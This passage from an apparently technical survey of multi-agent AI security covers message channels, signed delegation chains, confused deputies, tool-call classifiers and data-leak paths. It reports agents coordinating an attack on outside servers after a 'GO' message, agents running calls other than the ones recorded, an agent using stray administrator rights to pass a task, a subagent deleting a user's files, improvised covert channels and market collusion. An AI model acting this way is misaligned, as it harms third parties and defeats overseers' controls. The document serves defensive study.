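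This is in tension with the studies of errors, where removing links helped. Across nine layouts, Gregory and colleagues found that those with denser links lost less work (a correlation of −0.96). Nine layouts are too few to establish a general law, but the cause is clear. In a star, the hub relays every agent's information and soon carries every agent's labels. Adding agents reduced the spread of labels, but in the dense layouts the number of links to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, and seems the better first step because it adds no links.

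The penalty for the star topology arises partly because the hub retains information from earlier messages. An orchestrator has to read its subagents' findings to do its job, but a broker made of ordinary software can forward a message and keep nothing that affects the next one. With such a broker, a developer could inspect messages at a single point without labelling all later traffic. Gregory and colleagues did not simulate this arrangement.

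### Restricting the form, size and rate of messages

A developer can also replace free text with fixed fields. A subagent might return only a status chosen from a list, a file number and a count of errors. Hostile text on a web page can still mislead the subagent, but the subagent can't pass that text on to other agents. *APPA* (2026) uses this idea within a single agent. The agent creates a temporary branch of itself to read untrusted material, and the branch returns its result through a channel with a fixed schema. The parent agent's state doesn't change.

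Fixed fields can also prevent honest misunderstandings. In Reid and colleagues' example of the power cut, "stable" meant one thing to the grid agent and another to the agent that informed the public. A field that offered "no load", "partial load" and "full load" would have removed the ambiguity. But agents then cannot report anything the designer did not foresee. A free-text field that goes only to a human or a monitor would let them do so, and would have given the July agents that refused to join the attack a way to report it.

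Some information can still leak when the form is restricted. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could still carry a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A field with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so one with eight values carries at most 3 bits. An agent would need 86 such messages (256 / 3, rounded up) to smuggle out a 256-bit secret key, which would take nearly an hour and a half at one message a minute. A free-text field of 200 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 64, carries up to 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, enough to send the whole key in one message.

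A limit on each sender is weak in a large group. If 100 agents all have the key and each may send 3 bits a minute to the same recipient, together they can deliver 300 bits in the first minute. The limit has to apply to the total each recipient receives, or to the group as a whole.

Limits on size and rate slow leaks of large files and floods of messages, but they do little to stop a short, important message, such as one containing a working password. Agents on the July board posted an average of only about 58 messages and files each over five days, so a limit loose enough for ordinary teamwork would probably have let most of them through. If tighter limits keep agents from sending enough context, agents may repeat work or misunderstand their assignments, as Anthropic's subagents did when their instructions were too short.

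### Giving each task its own storage

Lampson's first requirement for a confined program was that it keep no memory between calls. For agents, the harness can start each run with an empty storage area that only that run's agents can access. When the run ends, the harness copies the result out through an approved channel and erases the rest. This stops agents from leaving notes for later runs and removes hostile text that would otherwise load again the next day.

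Erasing storage helps little if the next set of agents also shares it. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, for example, messages quickly returned. Separate storage would have stopped even the first exchange of notes in May.

Agents usually still share some resources, because they need software packages and giving each sandbox its own complete copy of a large repository is expensive. Even a shared service that only hands out files is a channel if one agent's requests change what another agent sees. Red-team tests can check for this by having one task try to affect another that is supposed to be separate.

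Agents also lose useful memory and may have to repeat searches, download the same files and relearn how a project works. A developer can save approved notes and load them into the next run, but the notes then become a channel that needs inspection. Erasure can also destroy evidence, so the developer should first save a copy that no agent can reach. OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory when it took the service offline.

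### How communication changed during training

These controls assume that agents may look for ways to communicate that they were not given. OpenAI's training records give some evidence that agents can learn to do this. OpenAI trains its leading models to work together through the collaboration tool. After the July incident, it found rare cases in training where agents had improvised channels even with the tool switched off. Typically, one agent would write a note to shared infrastructure as a reminder to itself or to test a system. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present and start using the same place to collaborate.

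OpenAI then measured how often this happened during one of the training runs for the model that drove the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, so a developer tracking only that rate would have missed a sharp rise in more serious cases, such as sharing data that the other agent was not supposed to have.

The measurement came from software that reviewed the models' chains of thought afterward. This kind of review can find communication that no one was looking for at the time, but it can miss cases where an agent did not write down what it was doing. The results also depend on how the software separates serious cases from minor ones. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so a sharp rise on the plot may still represent few cases. The measurement covered only one training run, and a different run might show a different trend.

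OpenAI believes that training rewarded agents for working together when they had the collaboration tool, and that they carried the habit over to situations where they did not have it. This is plausible, but OpenAI's account contains another explanation. The research model was in training while the message board on Artifactory existed, so if notes on the board helped some agents finish their tasks, training would have rewarded improvised communication directly, whether or not agents had the tool.

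An experiment could separate the two explanations. A developer would train four copies of a small model on the same tasks: one with the collaboration tool, one with shared storage that agents can write to, one with both, and one with neither. It would then put all four in a new environment with an unfamiliar side channel. If OpenAI is right, the copy trained with only the tool should use the side channel more than the copy trained with neither. If direct reward was the cause, the two copies trained with shared storage should use it most, whether or not they had the tool. Both explanations could be true, in which case the copy trained with both the tool and shared storage would probably use the side channel most.

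What a developer should change depends on where the habit comes from. If it comes from the tool, collaboration training should include cases where the right choice is to work alone. If it comes from leaky training environments, separate storage matters as much in training as in use. OpenAI has announced work on both. It is expanding its training on interactions between agents to make its models more robust to messages from unverified channels, and it is tightening the isolation of its research sandboxes.

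### Coordination without messages

Agents can also coordinate through the ordinary results of their work, which leaves a broker no message to inspect. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. The firms could not message each other, but each saw past prices, quantities and profits. This is a channel by the definition above, since each firm's output changed what the other observed. Lin and colleagues had earlier shown that models in such a market tend to divide it up, with each firm taking over one product.

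The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had an incentive to make a profit but no rules. In the second, the prompt included a ban on collusion. In the third, software outside the models monitored the public results for signs of collusion and responded with warnings, then fines, then suspension from the market. The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six model configurations. In three configurations, both firms ran on the same model, and in the other three, they ran on different models.

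| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Mean score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Outside enforcement | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

The score measures how much more specialised the firms were, and how much more concentrated the markets were, than if each firm had made its best response to the other. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 5 under enforcement, and the mean score fell in all six configurations. The written ban had little reliable effect. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the mean score was worse with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

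The paper explains the result with a simple condition. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from collusion, *p* the chance that the enforcer detects it and acts, and *S* the expected loss from the penalties. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

Written rules alone leave *S* at zero. The enforcer acted on public results, so it did not have to read the models' reasoning or prove that they had agreed to anything. It issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs received at least one warning or penalty, so being watched was not enough to make the models behave well.

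The size of the effect probably does not carry over to other settings. The enforcer watched for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers measured success with the same two quantities. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to fines on a measured quantity, not that they stopped colluding in every way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents could learn to stay just under fixed thresholds. The third condition also gave the firms a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover it, so the fines were not the only difference from the written ban. The market had only two firms, and the researchers name larger groups and direct communication between firms as the next things to test.

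Fines also work only on agents that have money and are trying to keep it. The simulated firms had the goal of making money, and the enforcer controlled their profits. A coding agent has no profits to fine, so a developer would have to stop its run or take away its tools. Those penalties would deter the agent only if it expected them and had the goal of finishing its task, though they would limit the damage either way.

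The finding that written rules are weak is more relevant to a developer, but it does not hold everywhere. In OpenAI's later experiments, its production harness and system prompt greatly reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure. Instructions may have contributed much of that reduction, since the system prompt tells agents to stay within bounds. One difference is that an agent can recognise breaking into a server as a forbidden action. In the market, each firm's job was only to choose quantities, and the harm came from the pattern that the two firms' choices formed over many rounds.

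## When a message from another agent counts as permission

A broker or a table of permitted links can ensure that a message reaches an agent only by an approved route, but the recipient still has to decide whether to act on it. That decision depends on who sent the message, whether its content is true, and whether the sender is allowed to authorise the action.

### Sender, truth and authority

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions with the example of a $100 expense claim. Suppose a payment agent receives a message saying that a manager has approved the claim, with a valid digital signature from the manager's agent. The signature identifies the sender but doesn't establish that the payment is authorized. The company's records may show that nobody approved the claim, perhaps because the manager's agent believed a forged email. Even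 if the manager did approve it, company policy may require two of three managers to sign.

Training a model to rank instructions does not ensure that it can tell whether a message is true. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent could ignore a document's request to override the agent's instructions and still believe the document's false description of the task.

Agents in the July 2026 incident built a system that verified who sent a message but not whether the sender had authority to approve an action. Early on July 13, one of them admitted on the message board that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Another agent then published a key that others could use to check that later messages came from the same author, and announced that future "GO" messages would need a signature. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had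 published keys and sent 429 signed messages, according to Greenblatt and colleagues. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even perfect signature checks would have changed little, because no agent on the board had any authority over the systems they were attacking.

Requiring several signatures makes a false approval harder to produce. Zhu and colleagues measure this with the authority cut, the smallest number of signers that an attacker must control to get a valid approval for a false claim. If the policy accepts certain sets of signers *Q* for an action, the cut is the size of the smallest set:

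κ = min |*Q*|.

Requiring one signature gives κ = 1, and requiring any two of three gives κ = 2. These figures assume each signer controls its own key. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one Artifactory credential, so a rule that counted each sandbox as a separate signer would have added no protection. Signers built on the same model also add less protection than signers built on different models, because they share some of the same errors.

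### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file because the compiler had permission to change it, even though the user did not.

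In a group of agents, the deputy is an agent with more permissions than the one making the request. Suppose a research agent can read incoming email, but only a payment agent can move money. Someone claims by email that the finance department has approved a refund, and the research agent passes this to the payment agent as a request. The payment agent pays the refund using its own access, and the bank sees a normal instruction from a customer it recognises.

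A language model is probably easier to confuse than the compiler was, because it may act on almost any sentence rather than only on a filename in the right place. Reid and colleagues attribute this weakness to models' implicit trust in upstream input, since training generally does not teach them to check the authority behind a prompt. In a variant they describe, an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it and delegates the forbidden action to that agent.

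Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. Users would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no user held one for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. Under Hardy's remedy, an agent's payment tool should check the permission that came with the request, not everything the payment agent is allowed to do.

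### How readily agents obey peers

Few studies directly compare how models respond to other agents and to users. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models. Of these, 17 (94.4%) carried out a harmful instruction from a direct prompt, 15 (83.3%) did so when the instruction was hidden in a document, and all 18 did so when another agent asked. The difference between a direct prompt and a request from another agent is therefore one model, and all of the models are now more than a year old.

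Agents also obey humans who have no right to instruct them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private email. The agents complied with most requests, disclosed 124 email records and refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious. This suggests that agents obey other agents less because they give them special deference than because they poorly understand who is entitled to instruct them.

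Proof of authority can make agents more likely to act on a claim without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, authenticated delegation, which combined proof of identity with a grant of authority, raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 chose to act on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points. It raised the rate for true claims by about as much. When the researchers later presented proof of identity alone, it did not make any of three models more likely to act on false claims.

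### How a user's limits get lost

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking and every agent is trying to help. In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and measures the general problem with 600 office tasks. In each task, the agents are assigned some work but need the user's approval for other actions. For example, they might have to prepare a batch of vendor payments without issuing any, although they have the tools to do both.

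Across five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, networks of peers in 0.7%, and hierarchies of supervisors and workers in 11.7%. Going from one level of supervisors to three raised the rate from 2.7% to 19.8%. When a limit was lost, this usually happened the first time one agent restated the task for another, and deeper hierarchies had more workers who could then act without it. But hierarchies also completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for peer networks, so developers can't simply avoid them.

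Mixing models made the problem worse. Hierarchies built only from GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks, and those built only from the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so in about 9%. The rate was 24.9% when Sol led Nano workers. Sol often left out the user's limit when it restated a task. Sol workers usually avoided the reserved actions anyway, but Nano workers often took them, so tests of Sol alone would not have revealed the higher rate.

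### Narrowing authority along a chain of three agents

A developer can attach a signed permission to the task instead of relying on agents to repeat a limit in prose. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that restricts scope, conditions, time and the number of further handoffs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that every action should be traceable to what a human user delegated and stay within it.

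Suppose a user asks an orchestrator at 9:00 to pay the week's supplier bills. The orchestrator delegates the bills from one supplier, Alder Print, to an invoice agent. The invoice agent finds a bill for $380 and asks a payment agent to pay it.

| Handoff | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires | Further handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | Read all invoices; pay listed suppliers | $2,000 in total | 17:00 | 2 |
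| Orchestrator to invoice agent | Read Alder Print's invoices; pay Alder Print's listed account | $400 in total | 12:00 | 1 |
| Invoice agent to payment agent | Pay invoice 118 to Alder Print's listed account | $380, once | 10:15 | 0 |

If *P*₀, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the permissions in the three rows, the rule is

*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀.

Each agent may pass on all or part of its authority, and may make the expiry earlier but not later. Before releasing money, the payment tool verifies the three signatures, checks that no handoff widened the permission, and compares the request with the last row.

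Suppose hostile text in the invoice tells the agents to send $3,800 to a new account. Even if both agents believe it, the tool rejects the payment, because the invoice agent was never given that authority and can't pass it on. But if the text inflates the bill from $380 to $395, the invoice agent can issue a permission for $395 and the tool will pay. The chain limits the loss to $400 but doesn't check whether the bill is correct.

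That limit holds only if the tool keeps a running total. Three permissions for $380 each would fit individually within the invoice agent's $400 limit, but together they would allow $1,140 in spending. The tool must also check for withdrawals. Otherwise, if the user withdraws the request at 10:05, the last permission stays valid for another ten minutes. Reid and colleagues argue that a withdrawal must interrupt agents in the middle of a long task, since a check at the start would miss a later withdrawal.

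Signatures don't protect against an attacker who has the signing key. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) therefore combines signed tokens tied to a task with a separately derived policy check, and tests the design against such attackers.

### Who should narrow the permissions

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing the user's limits. In the first, each agent passed a policy to the next and could narrow it but never widen it. This stopped every reserved action, but because agents could not foresee what later agents would need, it blocked up to 54.5% of the attempted calls that the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. In the invoice example, an orchestrator might bar the agents below it from the supplier register, leaving the payment agent without an account number.

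In the second, a separate component derived a policy from the user's original request and checked every call against it, regardless of what the agents had told one another. The check blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall, but some reserved actions still went through. The experiment automatically approved every call that the policy would have referred to the user. A real user might have stopped some of those actions, but would have had to spend time answering.

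This is evidence against letting language models decide how far to narrow a permission, but not against narrowing itself. An agent could instead ask a central service for a permission when it needs one, and the service could issue a short-lived permission that fits the user's request. Xu and colleagues did not test that combination, which seems the most promising of the three.

### The "GO" message

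In the July incident, the agent that received "GO" at first judged its authority correctly. According to OpenAI, it wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that its task covered the assigned target, "not external HF", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

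On the board, agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and GO largely to avoid disrupting each other's work. An agent could reasonably take a "GO" to mean that the moment was right, but not that the action was allowed. Greenblatt and colleagues found other agents making similar mistakes. One noticed that nobody had placed a HOLD on some cloud credentials and took this as permission to find out what they gave access to. Another announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for a veto and treated the silence as consent.

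A software check would have required a permission that no agent on the board could supply. That permission would have had to be unexpired, cover running code on Hugging Face's systems, and trace back through every handoff to someone entitled to grant it. OpenAI could not have granted it alone, because the servers belonged to Hugging Face. Agents cannot pass on authority they do not have, so even agreement among all 700 attackers would not have counted as permission.

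The check would also have needed to run where agents could not tamper with it. Hugging Face's platform accepted the exposed user credentials because they were valid, but a valid credential is weak evidence that whoever uses it has permission. OpenAI could have checked tool calls in its harness, but some agents had learned to run a different call from the one recorded.

Training alone could have made the agent more likely to stick to its first judgement. But suppose, for illustration, that training cut the chance of giving way to 1%. If 100 agents received such a message and responded independently, the chance that at least one would give way is

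1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Copies of one model probably do not respond independently, so the true figure could be lower, but then many copies might give way together.

### Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions

OpenAI concluded from the incident that its agents "are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with". In August 2026 it said it was building reinforcement learning environments, tasks in which a model learns from rewards, to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is also developing environments to teach them to stay within their original task and permissions, even when they meet persuasive agents or find exposed credentials. The announcement included no results.

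A model rewarded in training for refusing messages on unfamiliar channels might learn to obey anything on a familiar one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) offers a better rule, under which priority applies only among instructions authorised for the relevant operation and time, so the "GO" gained no priority from being the latest message.

Training would also have to cover social pressure. One July agent hesitated to ruin its own run for an experiment, then decided to go ahead after another agent urged it to honour its commitment. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) describes a test for this kind of pressure. It uses two versions of a conversation, with the same narrow agreement and the same later request to release something externally, but the peer cites the agreement as a reason to comply in only one version. Comparing responses to the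 two versions isolates the effect of that appeal, so a developer could use the test to check whether training had worked.

### Whether distrust prevents cooperation

One objection to making agents distrustful is that they will refuse legitimate requests, and some of the evidence supports it. When Zhu and colleagues showed Nemotron 3 Super a verified identity, it stopped acting on false claims, but its rate of acting on true ones also fell by 56.7 points. When the policy required two of three signatures, a Claude model took only 0.8% of the justified actions.

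*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied the level of trust between agents and found that higher trust helped collaboration but led agents to leak more information. The danger was greatest when the collaboration looked benign, because agents handled overtly malicious instructions better.

Software checks ease this trade-off because the agents can stay cooperative. In another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick requested a protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials with invalid authorisation. The tool carried out none of these requests because the check was designed to block them. This result doesn't measure the models' judgement, but it means that gullible agents could not make an unauthorised payment. After 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model the correct record, and each time it chose a safe way to continue the task. They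 did not compare this with a refusal alone, but it seems sensible for a check to return the relevant facts along with its decision.

Agents can often cooperate without new permission. For example, an agent can read a peer's search results, try the peer's suggestion about a bug, or accept a task that its own permissions already cover.

Even a correct refusal can harm the user if it comes halfway through a task. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then delegates collecting the documents to the letting agency's agent. If the process stalls there, the user can lose the deposit even though every authorisation rule was followed. The paper proposes including a compensating action in the permission itself, which for the flat might be authority to cancel the booking and request a refund.

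### What protocols and standards carry

OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token that specifies what it may do and usually expires. Many such tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. An extension called token exchange can record the user, the agent acting for that user and any earlier agents in the chain. The receiving service considers only the user and the current agent when deciding whether to allow a request.

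The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has an optional authorisation scheme that is based on OAuth and ties each token to a particular server. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent publish a card that lists its skills and the forms of identification it accepts. A2A leaves the receiving side to decide what an identified agent may do, and that decision is harder when the agents belong to different organisations.

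*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) argues that such systems should prevent an agent from exceeding the authority delegated to it, even when hostile text fully controls the agent. The paper examined MCP's authorisation model and three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Three of the four had no built-in way to confine an agent, and the fourth had only a partial one. No existing standard covered all eight of the paper's requirements on its own.

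The developer therefore has to narrow permissions at each handoff, keep running totals, handle withdrawals and make sure no tool can be reached without a check. Before that, someone must turn the user's request into permissions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) notes that agents receive their authority in natural language, which is inherently ambiguous. A request to "pay the week's supplier bills" leaves unclear whether the agent may pay a disputed bill, or one that arrives on Friday evening.

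## Limiting tools, singly and in combination

Least privilege is the rule that each agent gets only the permissions its current task needs. Computer scientists proposed it in the 1970s for ordinary programs, because it limits the damage an error or an attack can do. It also leaves the developer with fewer agents to investigate after an incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

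An agent may find and use permissions it was given unnecessarily, as happened in one of OpenAI's training runs. The agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set the post's "updated" time to a particular value, but the site offered no way to set the time. According to OpenAI, the agent searched its environment, found that its browser had full administrator rights, and used them to change the time. Publishing a post does not require administrator rights. Training then rewarded the agent for succeeding, which may have made it more likely to look for such rights again.

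Two other old security principles go with least privilege. The harness should refuse any call that no rule permits, and should check every call, including calls like ones it has already approved. Refusing by default makes the developer's mistakes easier to find, because an agent that lacks a permission it needs will fail at its task and someone will notice, whereas an agent with a permission it shouldn't have may work normally for months.

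### How a harness decides on a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the month's sales summary to the company's board. For each tool call the agent makes, the harness can check the tool, its arguments (inputs such as a recipient or a file name), the data involved and the task. It then allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person.

| Call | What settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
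| Read the sales file | The tool changes nothing, and the task needs the file | Allow |
| Email the summary to the board | The recipients and the content match the request | Allow |
| Email the payroll file to the board | The task does not involve payroll data | Deny |
| Email the summary to an unfamiliar address | The user may or may not have meant to include this person | Ask |

Three of these calls use the same tool, so a rule that looked only at the tool would treat them all alike.

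Real harnesses do not make this full judgement for every call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Tools that only read or search run without further checks. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later. Everything else, including web requests and the launch of subagents, goes to a classifier. OpenAI's Codex can likewise work in its own folder without approval but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI also requires approval for any connected tool labelled destructive, but this offers no protection if the tool's maker omitted the label.

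The task is the hardest of the four inputs to judge. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

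### Allowlists, task policies and temporary credentials

A fixed allowlist names the calls an agent may make on any task. It is fast and predictable, but it works well only for tools that do one narrow thing. An agent that may run any Python program can do almost anything its environment allows. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Claude Code has the same problem, and its automatic mode now ignores such broad rules.

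A policy written for each task can be much tighter, since the agent with the sales summary needs only one folder and one mailing list. But a person or a program has to write each policy. When Xu and colleagues derived policies from users' requests, as the previous section described, the check blocked few of the calls the tasks required but allowed some forbidden actions. In a group, each subagent also needs a policy for its own part of the task.

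Temporary credentials limit how long a permission lasts, but not what the agent does with it in the meantime. A credential issued for one run is useless to anyone who finds it the next week. Giving each run a separate credential also lets responders cut off one misbehaving run without affecting the others, which the shared Artifactory credential at OpenAI did not allow.

### Approval fatigue and the cost of interruptions

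In practice, people approve nearly every request, even though human approval should be the most flexible check because a person can judge a situation that no rule foresaw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, slightly above its earlier figure of 93%. It also reports an experiment in which a research company showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal request partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

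Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although testers who click through quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely.

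Users are more critical of larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests developers should ask users a few questions about the overall plan instead of many about single commands.

Interruptions also take time. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use that Trębacz and colleagues present, 720 of every 10,000 actions needed permission to go beyond the sandbox. If 100 agents each take 100 actions and a person spends 30 seconds on each request, the requests take

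720 × 30 seconds = 6 hours.

Some users respond to permission prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. A control that most people tolerate may therefore prevent more harm than a stricter one they disable.

### A second model as reviewer

OpenAI released auto-review for Codex in April 2026 to reduce these interruptions. The agent still works in its sandbox. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website, a second model assesses the request based on the user's intentions, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. The second model approves or denies the request and gives a reason. After a denial, the agent has to find a safer approach or ask the user, and repeated denials end the run. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this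 "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. The agents found another way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people were interrupted 3 times instead of 720. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack.

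An outside test was less favourable. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to run 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Anthropic's equivalent mode. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, which should if anything have made the test harder for Claude. The testers used their own browser tools, without either company's built-in protections, and OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

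Trębacz and colleagues do not present auto-review as a guarantee. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. A model that hides its intentions could also write a request that looks harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

Inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so anything the orchestrator asks for looks authorised to a reviewer. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task, while the original request is still visible, and can refuse the handoff. It runs the classifier again on the subagent's whole history before the result goes back, in case hostile text misled the subagent. This second check can only add a warning, so the orchestrator still receives the result and has to decide how far to trust it.

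### The production harness and the hundredfold reduction

In the test OpenAI built after the July incident, its production harness and system prompt could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran auto-review on recorded trajectories from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trajectory tested.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its wording ("can drop") suggests that some conditions gave smaller reductions. The baseline models had short, generic system prompts, and OpenAI replaced the prompt and the harness together, so the result does not show how much of the reduction came from software that blocks actions and how much came from instructions that the model could have ignored. Testing each change alone would separate the two effects. OpenAI's report also names ChatGPT's harness in one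 passage and Codex's in another.

If, hypothetically, half of all agents tried to compromise infrastructure at baseline, fewer than 0.5% would do so with the production setup, but that could still mean nearly 50 agents out of 10,000. The replay with auto-review shows which recorded actions the reviewer would have flagged, but it cannot show what the July agents would have tried after a denial, and those agents kept looking for new routes when something blocked them.

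### When permissions combine

All these checks can approve every agent in a group and still allow the group to do something forbidden. Suppose agent A can read private files and send messages to agent B, but cannot contact anyone outside. Agent B cannot read the files but can send email. Neither agent can leak the files alone, but together they can:

private files → A → B → outside

A diagram can show whether private data could leave a larger group of agents. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if anything the first writes can reach the second, whether by message, shared folder or side channel. Private data can leave if a path of arrows leads from an agent that can read it to an agent that can send data outside, or if one agent can do both.

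Whether data can leak depends on the direction in which messages can travel. If B could write to A but A could not write to B, there would be no path from the files to the outside. An intermediate agent can create a path even if it has no tools. Suppose three agents can read private files, four others can send email, and all seven exchange messages only with an orchestrator. The orchestrator can only write messages, but it connects every reader to every sender, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs that could leak data. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal any of these pairs.

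The developer can break a path by removing a permission or an arrow, or by inspecting what passes along it. With an orchestrator in the middle, inspecting its messages to the four senders is probably the least disruptive option, because the readers can still report what they find.

The test gives false alarms. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses this kind of path only for screening, because separate steps on the path may carry unrelated information. For example, A might send B nothing but meeting times. The graph also doesn't record the order of events, so the test flags a possible leak even if B sends its last email before A opens the first file.

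Overlooking an arrow or a sender is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. An agent that searches the web belongs in *S*, since every search sends text to an outside server. Developers can also misjudge which data are private. In an example from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), one agent might know the name behind each customer number, a second which medical products each number bought, and a third which illness each product treats. No agent can tell from its own data who is ill, but anyone who combines the three sets can work it out. A developer who labelled only obviously private files would find no readers in this system and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

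A check on the combined data can catch this. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) studied pieces of a record that were held by separate agents and could be combined by a later agent. Checking agents one at a time let the forbidden combination through in 413 of 480 trials, while checking across the group let it through in none. Permitted work succeeded equally often under both, in 459 of 480 trials. The later agent's proposed actions were kept the same in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of the check but doesn't show how agents might change their behaviour in response to it.

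Another option is to limit a whole chain of agents to the tools that every agent on it may use, as *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes. The chain also takes on the strictest policy of any of its members. If *T*ᵢ is the set of tools that agent *i* may use, a chain of agents 0 to *k* may use

*T*₀ ∩ *T*₁ ∩ … ∩ *T*ₖ.

In the example with A and B, this set contains neither the file reader nor email, so the leak cannot happen. But people create specialised agents so that each can have different tools. An orchestrator with no tools would leave its subagents with none, so a practical version would have to count the tools an agent may delegate as well as those it may use itself.

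Redacting every sensitive value in every message would also stop leaks, but it lowered task success by 30 to 65 percentage points in AgentLeak, an earlier benchmark cited in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026). Checking only the final output missed 41.7% of the violations. AgentLeak tested only one arrangement of two agents, so the figures may differ for larger groups.

### The Rule of Two

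A simpler rule looks for three properties that are dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of them in one session:

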